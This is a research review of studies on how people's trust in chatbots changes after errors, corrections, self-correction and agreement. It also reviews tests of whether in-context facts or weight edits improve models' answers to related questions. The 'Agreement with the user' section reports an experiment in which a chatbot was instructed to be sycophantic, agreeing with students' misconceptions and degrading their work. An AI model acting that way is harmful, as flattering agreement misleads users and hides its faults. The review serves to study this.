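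To measure the function, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer question x correctly, then showed them how the model had answered x′ and let them revise their estimate. The change in belief is the difference between the two estimates. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from two collections that developers use to test language models. The questions covered 79 tasks, ranging from school subjects and law to logic puzzles.

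For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people did not change their estimate. This makes sense when the questions are unrelated. For example, a right answer about a television sitcom gave people little reason to expect a right answer in arithmetic. Some respondents may also have kept their first estimate because that was the quickest way to finish the survey.

Vafa and colleagues learned little from pairs of questions that left people's beliefs unchanged, so they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later questions. BERT identified these pairs fairly well from the text of the two questions. Knowing only whether both questions came from the same task also helped, though less. Seeing the answer to one question is therefore much more likely to change people's beliefs about another if both are about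 the Suez Canal than if the two are chosen at random.

People also changed their beliefs more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For random pairs, the average probability of a change, as estimated by BERT, was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. After a correction, the user would probably lower their estimate for the neighbouring question because of the error, and would be less likely to raise it again when the AI repeats the date. But the survey always showed a single answer, while a correction involves a wrong answer followed by the AI repeating the user's own answer to the same question. The researchers suggest that beliefs after several answers might be calculated from the single-answer data using Bayes' rule, but they leave testing this to later work.

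### Errors that look easy

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) later argued in *Human Learning about AI* that these patterns arise because people judge an AI as they would judge another person. Most people expect someone who is good at mathematics to be good at physics too, but not necessarily to know literature, so an AI's answer in mathematics changes what they expect of it in physics but not in literature. People also assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for the AI, so they see an error on an easy question as a sign of low ability.

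One study used 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. In one experiment, 911 participants predicted whether it would solve a problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different one, and predicted again. They lost more confidence when it failed on a problem that people find easy than on one that people find hard, although failing the easy problem was no stronger evidence that it would fail others.

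A field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents used real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistakes were equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice about baby food. Belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the less understandable mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen those mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

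These results matter for corrections because users can correct only what they know, and questions often seem easy to people who know the answer. The errors users catch may be the ones that most damage their opinion of the chatbot. The kind of mistake also matters. A person could easily give the year when digging started, so that error should lower users' opinion of the Suez chatbot less than answering with the year of the moon landing.

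Anthis and colleagues found less support for the idea in their diagram experiment, where errors on easy diagrams did not reduce people's use of the tool significantly more than errors on hard ones did. Their experiment used a different kind of task from the mathematics experiment and measured use of the tool rather than belief. It is still uncertain how much the difficulty of a corrected question matters.

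A human-like manner may also encourage people to judge an AI as they would judge a person. In a further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people repeatedly chose between an AI and a human for two kinds of mathematics problem. The AI did better than the human on the hard problems and worse on the easy ones. At the end, 34% of those who had used an AI with a name and a typing effect chose it for both kinds, compared with 15% of those who had used an impersonal "black box". A chatbot that thanks its user for a correction also behaves like a person, so it might likewise lead users to choose it for tasks it does badly.

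### When a better model misleads people more

People's expectations can make a better model less useful in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable calculus problems may assume it can do all mathematics and rely on it for single-variable calculus, where it fails. The user of the first model sees its limits and uses it only for arithmetic.

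To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the actual answers of eight language models. They scored each pair of questions as follows:

score = y·b + w(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the predicted belief that the model will answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is higher when b is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The weight w sets how much the wrong answers count. If a wrong answer harms a user w times as much as a right one helps, relying on the model makes sense only when b is at least w/(1 + w). This threshold is 50% when w = 1 and 99% when w = 99. The researchers then averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1.

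GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379), where the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored highest (0.392). Because a stronger model gives more right answers, people expect more of it and are more confident in the answers it gets wrong.

But the gap is small. Because the score weights errors so heavily, it is close to people's average doubt about the model's wrong answers. It implies about 62% confidence in GPT-4's errors and 61% in Alpaca's. The rescaling also removes most of the effect of how many errors each model makes. GPT-4 makes fewer, so relying on it could still lead to fewer serious mistakes in total. The beliefs are also predictions, based on survey judgements about an unnamed model rather than GPT-4 or Alpaca in particular.

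All eight models date from around 2023, and current ones would get far more of these questions right. The problem remains, though, because a user who has seen a long run of right answers may be less prepared for the next wrong one. In the paper's example, Llama 2 70B kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats such unevenness as a basic feature of generative AI. It starts from the premise that a model can be reliable on one prompt and confidently wrong on another that looks similar.

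If accuracy is this uneven, a right or wrong answer to one question is weak evidence of how the chatbot will do on similar questions. A user who takes the repeated date as proof that the chatbot now knows about the canal would overrate it, but deciding after one wrong date that it knows nothing about the canal could underrate it just as badly.

### From one task to the next

The Vafa survey suggests that people judge an AI separately on unrelated subjects, at least after seeing a single answer. They seem to do this less when they spend longer with the same AI. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work through three tasks with one simulated assistant, over 7,200 trials in total. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied, and participants saw the true answer after every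 trial.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy seemed to carry over from one task to the next. If someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their belief at the start of the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 in a simpler one. Some of this link could reflect optimistic people giving high estimates every time. But when the researchers left participants' own estimates out of the analysis, the AI's true accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. Since the order was random, that suggests real carryover.

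Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark. This seems too strict, because participants didn't know that the three accuracy levels were unrelated, and it is reasonable to expect a system that does one thing badly to do others badly too. But people may keep this expectation for too long. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

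Within each task, people moved their estimates about 0.52 times as far as a Beta-Binomial model would (0.47 to 0.49 times in other analyses), so they responded more slowly to both good and bad news.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how much one correction might affect people's estimates for other tasks. In the Suez example, a single error should lower the estimate from 80% to 73%. Someone who moves half as far ends at about 76%. If 30% to 40% of that change carries over to an unrelated task, their estimate for that task falls by between one and two points. Counting the repeated date as a success would raise it again by about half a point at most. An experiment would struggle to detect a correction effect that small, so researchers would do better to look for it in closely related questions.

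In the same experiment, people were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in their own ability. The Suez user has little confidence in their own answer to a neighbouring question, so even slightly overrating the chatbot could determine whether they rely on it.

### Slow recovery after confident errors

By these estimates, a single error should not matter much, but people who use a chatbot regularly may catch several. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study the effect of a run of errors. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions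 had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

For most of the game, the displayed confidence was a fair guide to whether the AI was right. But one group saw the AI answer questions 11 to 15 wrongly with high confidence. This group later bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They also became worse at judging when the AI was right. A third group saw five right answers with low confidence instead, and their bets fell much less.

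The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Estimated change in bets (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

After five errors, people's bets had still not recovered by the last 20 questions, even though the AI's confidence had been a fair guide again for some time. But people had largely relearned when to believe the AI. Their share of correct decisions rose from 86% to 90%, close to the 92% of the group that saw no confident errors.

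The bets measure belief in the AI imperfectly, because participants could also bet that an answer was wrong. A low bet may mean that someone no longer trusted the displayed confidence or their own reading of it.

In another version, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type of question with the errors and by more than half as much, 0.53 cents, on the other type. This carryover is larger than the one Biswas and colleagues measured, perhaps because the two types of question alternated in a single session.

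Chatbots often state wrong facts without any sign of doubt, so users will often be correcting confident errors. One correction might have little effect on trust, while several in a row could lower it for a long time and on other subjects too. That loss of trust would counter any tendency to overrate the chatbot for accepting the corrections. But the simulated AI never acknowledged an error or repeated the right answer.

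## Experiments in which a system admits its error or appears to learn

When a user corrects a date and the chatbot thanks them and repeats the right one, it may seem to have learned something. That impression could offset the error, or even raise the user's opinion of the chatbot above what it was before. Researchers have tested how people react when they watch a system improve, hear that it can learn or see it admit a mistake. The results are the best support so far for the idea that corrections make people overrate a system, but most of these experiments measured people's willingness to use the system, not what they thought it knew.

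### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

The idea that people avoid algorithms because algorithms can't learn is decades old. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) trace it to a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and note that most writing on the subject relied on anecdotes. Their participants thought algorithms were better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but much worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

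Across seven preregistered studies in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid an algorithm's advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to trust and choose it.

A user who holds this belief should be surprised when a chatbot accepts a correction, and may raise their opinion of it a good deal. But some people in the email experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues expected the classifier to learn even without feedback. The Reich studies also appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and people who have since used chatbots every day may start from a different belief. Someone who already thinks that AI learns all the time should change their opinion little after seeing one more sign of learning.

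### Software that improves with practice

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested whether people rely more on an algorithm after watching it get better. They asked 452 online workers to imagine managing a call centre and to forecast the number of calls on a given day. Participants knew the centre averaged 5,000 calls a day and saw six clues, such as the day of the week and recent sales. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth forecast, which determined their bonus.

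The researchers gave every participant an adviser for the ninth forecast and introduced it as either "Prediction Software" or an "Industry Expert". Some participants first encountered the adviser in that round. The others had seen its forecasts, and the true number of calls, in every practice round. In one version, the adviser's error fell from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth, averaging 6.3%. In the other, the error averaged 5.5% with no steady improvement and was also 4.5% in the eighth round. The improving adviser had the worse record overall.

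In the ninth round, participants made a forecast, saw the adviser's and could then revise their own. Berger and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (adviser's forecast − first forecast)

For example, someone who starts at 5,000 calls, sees a forecast of 6,000 and settles on 5,600 gives the advice a weight of 60%. The averages were as follows:

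| What participants had seen of the adviser | Software | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Eight forecasts without steady improvement | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Eight forecasts with steady improvement | 63.6% | 54.9% |

People who had watched the software make errors without improving relied on it much less than people who had not seen it work (p < 0.01). Those who had watched it improve relied on it more than those who had seen no improvement (p < 0.05), even though the improving software performed worse on average. Improvement did not increase reliance on the human expert in the same way, perhaps because people assume that humans learn.

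These differences are large but may not show overrating. The improving software's last four errors averaged about 4.8%, better than the other version's overall average, so a sensible forecaster might well have preferred it. People also gave it less weight than the 74.6% given to software they had not yet seen make an error, although the researchers did not test that gap. Improvement seems to have restored most of the reliance lost when people saw errors, without raising it above what it would have been had they seen none.

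The software in the Berger experiment also showed its improvement on new days, with new numbers of calls. A corrected chatbot improves only its answer to the question it just got wrong, and the user supplied that answer. To match the experiment, the chatbot would have to answer several more questions about the canal, with the user checking each one.

Berger and colleagues asked about learning in a pretest with 267 other people. Those who saw an improving adviser agreed more strongly that it had, for example, "gained a good understanding" of how to estimate the number of calls. So people notice improvement and interpret it as understanding, at least of the task where they saw it.

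### Labels and records of improvement

People may use an algorithm more if it is described as learning, even if they don't see it improve. In *Preventing algorithm aversion*, Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025) added a "learning" label to some algorithms. Across five studies, 1,167 people did financial or healthcare tasks with money at stake, and they used the labelled algorithms more than the unlabelled ones. Once the accuracy of the advice passed a certain threshold, use of the labelled algorithms also increased more than use of the unlabelled ones.

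This seems to conflict with the face-detector experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, where telling people that the system would update made no detectable difference. But Honeycutt's participants estimated accuracy, while Chacon and colleagues measured use. A label could increase use without changing beliefs about accuracy, as adjustable forecasts did in the Dietvorst experiments. For instance, people might try a learning algorithm because they expect it to be worth using later.

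*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) compared how people judge improving and steady performance in humans and AI. Of the 905 participants, 794 took part in the three experiments that made this comparison. They saw the record of a job candidate or an AI system and said how strongly they would recommend the candidate or system, which the researchers scored from 1 to 10. An improving candidate started lower and ended at the level a steady candidate had held throughout.

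On average, people preferred humans to AI by less when both had improved than when both had been steady. The difference was 0.79 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 1.28. But a smaller preference for humans doesn't always mean a better opinion of the AI, since it can also come from a worse opinion of the human. The separate results imply the following effects of improvement on each rating:

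| Experiment | People | What they saw | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 | Photographs of tattoos | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 195 | Graphs for four occupations | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 391 | Photographs or graphs for tattoo design | +0.4 | −0.8 |

In the first experiment, people recommended an improving AI less than a steady one, presumably because its early tattoo was visibly worse. In the last, most of the change came from lower ratings of improving humans. Only the second experiment clearly fits the idea that signs of learning raise people's opinion of an AI, though it measured whether people would recommend the AI.

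In Experiment 3, 52 people rated where good performance came from, on a scale from innate talent (1) to learned skill (10). They gave improving performers 7.74 and steady ones 5.45. Milczarski and colleagues suggest that people might see an improving AI in the same way, but this experiment covered only human performers.

### A chatbot that corrects its own mistake

The experiment closest to a real chat is in Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026). They had 120 people talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk about topics like favourite dishes. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the claim, and then the small talk resumed.

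A third of the participants then received a correction from Drew, a third from a web page and a third from "Dr. Kerry", a chatbot presented as an expert. Afterwards, participants rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise on seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |
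| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But people rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on both trustworthiness and expertise when it had corrected itself. These differences were statistically significant (p between 0.02 and 0.04) and moderately large, at about 0.6 standard deviations.

Some participants cited learning to explain their ratings. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", and another that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made them more confident in Drew. Others took the correction as a sign of honesty, or decided that the original error was an honest mistake. Sen and Lee argue that people turn a single correction into a general expectation that the chatbot will be reliable in future, which might lead them to overrate it.

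But the evidence for that last step is thin. It consists of answers to open questions, which one researcher sorted into themes, and the paper gives no count of how many people mentioned learning. Sen and Lee also cite the update message in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues as proof that demonstrating improvement works, but every group in that experiment saw the same improvement and only the message differed.

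The ratings also lack a baseline. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error "without damaging the chatbot's credibility", but no group talked to a Drew that made no error, and nobody rated Drew before the error came to light. If an error-free Drew would have scored 6.0 for expertise, self-correction left it half a point worse off, but if it would have scored 5.0, self-correction left it half a point better off. The experiment shows only that Drew was rated higher when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it, which may be because outside correction is unusually damaging.

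The reported degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people in an analysis, also imply that the main comparisons covered about 102 participants, not 120. With about 34 people per group and p-values this close to 0.05, a few missing participants could affect whether the results are statistically significant.

The biggest difference from the Suez example is that the user did not correct Drew. Most participants probably didn't know that the claim was false, so the correction revealed the error to them. Drew also asked for their reasoning and challenged it with evidence, showing knowledge that the other two groups never saw from it. Participants may have rated its expertise higher because of that knowledge, not because they thought it had learned. Dr. Kerry, who supplied the evidence in another group, scored 5.59 for expertise, almost the same as the self-correcting Drew, so people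 may just credit whoever provides the right information.

If so, the result might not apply when the user corrects the chatbot. In the Suez chat, the user supplies the right information and would have to forget doing so to give the chatbot credit for it. An experiment could test this by having the same chatbot correct itself in one group and accept the same correction from the user in another.

### Corrected typing errors

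*Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which Sen and Lee cite, seems to supply the missing comparison with an error-free chatbot. Sen and Lee write that agents who corrected their own errors came across as "more humanlike and capable than error-free agents". The errors in that paper were typing mistakes, not wrong facts.

In one of its experiments, 385 people chatted with Angela, a simple program that asked them personal questions. For half of them, Angela typed "helo" instead of "help" and "talking" instead of "taking", and corrected both in the next message. These participants rated Angela as more human than the others did (3.99 against 3.27 on a seven-point scale), but not as significantly more helpful (4.91 against 4.70, p = 0.17).

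In two other experiments, people did expect more help from an agent that corrected a typing mistake. Ratings were 5.12 against 4.02 when participants looked at a screenshot of a customer service chat, and 4.59 against 4.10 when they watched the messages appear one by one. In the second experiment, the effect on expected helpfulness did not differ detectably for participants who knew the agent was a chatbot.

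Bluvstein and colleagues also separated the effect of an error from the effect of correcting it, which few of the studies on factual errors have done. Among 518 people, the agent scored 4.07 for humanness when it corrected its typing mistakes, 3.50 when it left them and 3.45 when it made none, so mistakes made it seem more human only when it corrected them. A similar experiment with factual errors, in which people estimated the agent's accuracy on other questions, would come close to measuring the correction effect.

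But seeming human or helpful is different from seeming knowledgeable. The researchers report that people did not treat typing mistakes as a sign of the agent's general competence, and they leave open whether incorrect information would have other effects. Sen and Lee therefore go further than the paper when they use the word "capable". A typing mistake reveals almost nothing about what someone knows, while a wrong date for the Suez Canal is direct evidence of ignorance, so correcting the date has to make up for a worse impression.

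The humanness result could still matter indirectly. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that people judge an AI more as they would judge a person when it behaves like one. People learn from being corrected, and someone corrected on a date may well read up on the subject. If a gracious reply makes the chatbot seem more human, the user might expect it to learn from the correction too.

### Agreement with the user

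When a chatbot accepts a correction, users may take its agreement as a sign that it knows the subject. This would be a mistake, because small models often accept false corrections too. Researchers call the tendency to agree too readily sycophancy.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied the effects of chatbot sycophancy on 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had two faulty programs to fix, with a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the researchers instructed one to support the student's ideas whether or not they were right. The other usually pointed out misconceptions. The students wrote down their own theories about the faults before they started, so the sycophantic chatbot had ideas to agree with.

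With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their programs. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They asked both chatbots about equally many questions based on misconceptions and relied on both about equally often, but they spent much more of their time following bad advice with the sycophantic one.

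Yet the students' ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. In interviews, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, five had noticed something unrelated to agreement, such as the formatting, and seven described differences like one chatbot reinforcing their ideas. Several blamed their own questions for the poor answers. One student, who had followed the sycophantic chatbot's bad advice, said of chatbots in general that "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me", a belief that could lead users to treat a chatbot's agreement as confirmation.

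The sycophantic chatbot gave worse help but got similar ratings, so the students overrated it relative to the other one. Its agreement hid its faults, but the ratings do not suggest that agreeing made it look better than a chatbot that argued back. Students thought they had improved their programs more with the less sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.04), so they had some sense of the difference in results. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in perceived reliability in either direction.

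Some students were suspicious when a chatbot agreed with them. One said that agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt". Twelve said that chatbots they used in everyday life gave inconsistent answers in an effort to agree with them. Users like these might think less of a chatbot that immediately accepts their correction, particularly if they have seen it agree with them when they were wrong.

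Another difference is that the Suez user knows the right date and can tell that the chatbot's new answer is correct, while the students had no such check. Their situation is closer to the Suez user's at the next question, when the user asks about the shares and perhaps suggests a year. If the chatbot agrees with a wrong guess, the user may find it more convincing because the chatbot recently agreed about the opening date. Bo and colleagues did not test this sequence.

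### From learning to knowing related things

To overrate the chatbot on the neighbouring question, the Suez user has to believe that it can learn and also conclude that it now knows more about the canal in general.

None of the experiments in which a system showed learning or corrected itself measured whether people who think an AI can learn also expect it to do better on related questions, so that remains an assumption. Berger and colleagues measured reliance on the next forecast of the same kind, and Milczarski and colleagues measured recommendations. Sen and Lee came closest by asking participants to rate Drew's expertise, but the ratings were of Drew as a whole. Participants didn't rate how likely Drew was to be right about another food, or about something unrelated to health.

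A simple calculation shows how strong the assumption has to be. The wrong date should lower the Suez user's estimate from 80% to about 73%. Suppose the user thinks there is some chance, p, that the correction taught the chatbot the whole topic, in which case it would get 95% of questions about the canal right. The estimate for a neighbouring question is then

(1 − p) × 73% + p × 95%

If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has learned the topic, the estimate is about 75%, which is 2 points too high but still below the 80% from before the error. The estimate would return to 80% if the user put that chance at about one third. So a user who mildly suspects that the chatbot has learned something will usually think less of it than before, while still overrating it slightly. A user who is convinced that it has learned the topic would end up well above 80%.

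The best evidence on how far people expect an AI's learning to spread is still the email experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues. People who gave feedback in that experiment also expected the classifier to do better on similar emails. But those emails closely resembled the old ones, whereas the year of the share purchase and the opening date are related only in that both concern the canal.

Yale Alumni Magazine's *Want to be credible* describes research by Reich and Maglio in which product reviewers who admitted an earlier mistake were more credible, but only if the mistake concerned a similar product. Reich's explanation is that readers think the reviewer has learned from the mistake and so gained expertise. This suggests that the benefit of admitting an error might be similarly limited for AI models.

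If people treat chatbots the same way, a correction about the Suez Canal would make them expect better answers about the share purchase but not about the boiling point of ethanol. The inference is reasonable for a human reviewer, because someone who has bought the wrong blender has probably learned something about blenders. It is reasonable for a chatbot only if a correction improves its answers to related questions.

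## Model tests of whether a correction improves answers to related questions

Researchers don't need users to test whether a correction improves a model's answers to related questions. They can give the model a fact and mark its answers to other questions. In these tests, the fact often improves answers that depend on it, though less reliably than a user might assume. There is little sign that it improves answers to related questions that don't depend on it.

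### Where a corrected answer comes from

Tran found that asking again in a fresh chat corrected none of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 81 trivia questions it had got wrong twice, while supplying the answer corrected most of them. Asking again in the same chat corrected one answer by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth (1% to 4%).

The model needed text that contained the answer, but the text did not have to come from the user. In another test, Tran gave four models a sentence from documents about each question. The models fixed 67% to 76% of their persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, but only 2% to 12% when it did not.

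Tran repeated the main test with more questions and three other models, the largest being Qwen2.5-32B. Asking again fixed at most 3% of persistent errors, and asking in a new chat fixed at most 5%. Giving the model the answer fixed around 90%, except in Mistral-7B, which sometimes repeated the user's answer and then rejected it.

These percentages are weak evidence about the best current models. Tran tested no closed models, asked for short answers and did not prompt the models to reason about their persistent errors. A stronger model has more facts in its weights, and reasoning might help it recall one that it would miss in a quick answer. A chatbot with web search could also look up the date as soon as the user expressed doubt. But if a fact is in neither the weights nor the context, any model has to work it out or guess.

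### Following the consequences of one fact

A model may still be able to combine the user's fact with its own knowledge. Researchers measure how well it does this by testing for ripple effects, the further changes that a new fact requires.

A widely used set of these tests is RippleEdits, from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of its edits gives Prince a new sibling, here called Nicholas Carminowe. The table applies four kinds of question to that edit and to the Suez Canal. The last column gives the scores of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which was given each new fact in its prompt. The ranges cover three sets of facts: recent ones, random ones and ones about popular subjects.

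| What the question tests | Prince has a new sibling | The canal opened in 1869, not 1859 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | The canal was not yet open in 1865 | 31–69% |
| Facts two steps away | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | The US president at the opening was Ulysses Grant, not James Buchanan | 66–100% |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | The canal from Port Said to Suez opened in 1869 | 100% |
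| Facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother is the same person | Britain bought its shares in 1875 | 73–100% |

GPT-3 did worst on logical consequences, partly because it declined to answer in 49 of 100 sampled responses to these questions. Declining was sometimes reasonable, since the prompts began with "Imagine that" and many of the facts were false. A true correction, stated plainly, might produce fewer refusals.

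The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that the model had answered correctly before the change, and they checked that it could supply the supporting facts. To say who was president when the canal opened, a model must combine the year from the user with the name from its weights. RippleEdits tests whether the model can do this when it has both.

In an ordinary chat, the second fact may be missing or wrong. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, give the example of someone who graduated from a university. If the model places the university in the wrong city, it will also place the graduate in the wrong city, however well it uses the new fact. Likewise, a corrected chatbot could apply the year 1869 correctly and still name the wrong president if it has the wrong president for that year.

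### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

On average across all the tests in RippleEdits, stating the fact in the prompt beat ROME, a common method of editing a model's weights, by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another.

In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found a larger gap. They made up short life stories, such as one about Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States and later lived in South Korea. They then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, questions that required both the story and general knowledge, such as which currency people use in the country where Jacobson was born. They also asked the general questions directly, such as which currency the United States uses.

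| How the model received the story | Questions that depend on the story | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.0% | 91.2% |
| In the prompt | 63.1% | 86.2% |
| Through the best standard weight edit | 16.0% | 91.3% |
| Through PropMEND | 64.0% | 93.6% |

The team trained its own editing method, PropMEND, to make new facts usable in other questions. It matched the prompt on familiar kinds of question, but scored 17.7% against the prompt's 51.9% when both the subjects and the relations between them were new.

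Other work on weight edits also finds that a new fact carries over poorly to related questions. Dong and colleagues describe a model that learns of a new US president but still names the previous president's wife as first lady. After a standard edit, the version of Llama 3 they used got 18.6% of such logical consequences right. The score rose to 58.7% when they worked out the consequences first and edited those into the weights too, so most of the improvement came from supplying more facts.

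An edit's location in the model can also limit how well it works on multi-step questions. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that an edit in a late layer can come too late for the next step of reasoning to use it. Repeating the edit in more than one place roughly doubled accuracy on two-step questions.

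Edits also change facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an older open model, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). On average, 63% of the facts that should have changed did, but so did 65% of those that should have stayed the same. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that updating one fact made some correct answers wrong, up to five links away from that fact.

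A correction in a chat avoids most of this damage. It also puts the fact in the model's context, which has worked best for answering questions that depend on it, at least while the correction remains there.

### When the new fact contradicts the old one

Jacobson's story didn't contradict anything the model had learned in training, whereas a correction usually contradicts what the model has just said. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested how much this difference matters. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking a statement about cause and effect, then asked a yes-or-no question that built on it. Guessing would get half right.

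The models answered 90% to 100% of questions correctly when the statement agreed with common knowledge. When it added something new, for example that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they correctly answered 60% to 75% of questions like whether rain improves Timmy's health. They did little better than guessing when the statement contradicted common knowledge.

This result is weaker evidence against corrections than it appears, because the contradictory statements were deliberately false. One was that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether rain helps cacti grow. A model that answers from what it knows about rain arguably gives the more useful reply. The Suez user supplies a true date that fits everything else the model may know about the 1860s, so the model should be able to resolve the conflict more easily.

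Tests with longer chains of questions give mixed results. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) found that adding new facts to the context could cut accuracy on such questions by more than 80%. On 300 questions, Llama 3.1 8B often abandoned its original line of reasoning when it met a changed fact, sometimes to try to resolve the contradiction. The researchers largely avoided this by having the model plan its steps with blanks in place of names, then fill in the blanks.

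Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, report that models often answer from outdated knowledge in their weights even when newer facts are in the context. GPT-4o got 52% of their questions right with an earlier method of supplying facts and 74% with their new method, which checks each step of the reasoning. The improvement doesn't clearly confirm their diagnosis, because when a step looks wrong but the model is confident in it, the new method keeps the model's own answer, which they suspect is outdated. With GPT-3.5, repairing broken chains of reasoning helped about as much as choosing between knowledge in the weights and facts in the context.

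Training can make models much better at using supplied facts. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to acknowledge a new fact, decide whether it was relevant and only then reason from it. The model reached 90.2% on multi-step questions, about 18 points higher than before. So even a small model can learn to follow the consequences of a new fact well, and the low scores elsewhere don't reflect a fixed limit. Those scores also come from models now at least a year old.

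### Neighbouring questions

None of these results shows that a correction helps with the year of the share purchase, which does not depend on the opening date. RippleEdits could not have shown such an improvement, because it tests facts that should stay the same using only questions the model had already answered correctly.

Liu, Durrett and Choi used the same collection without removing the questions that the model got wrong. This makes their results unusually relevant, although they were studying something else. They tested Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 2,099 questions whose answers the new fact should not change and did not contain. For example, they might tell the model who Prince's sibling is and then ask about his mother. The model got 27.7% right without the new fact and 28.7% with it. On questions that did depend on the new fact, accuracy rose from 9.2% to 22.4%.

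The model got more than 70% of the neighbouring questions wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve, but its one-point gain could easily be chance. A bigger model might do better if a true fact helped it recall others it had already learned. But many of the new facts in the collection were invented, so they would do little to help it recall real ones.

Extra text can also make answers to related questions worse. In the test with life stories, accuracy on the direct questions fell from 91.2% to 86.2% when the story was in the prompt. On three other sets of questions, it fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. A drop like this would make users overrate the model more, even if their expectations stayed the same.

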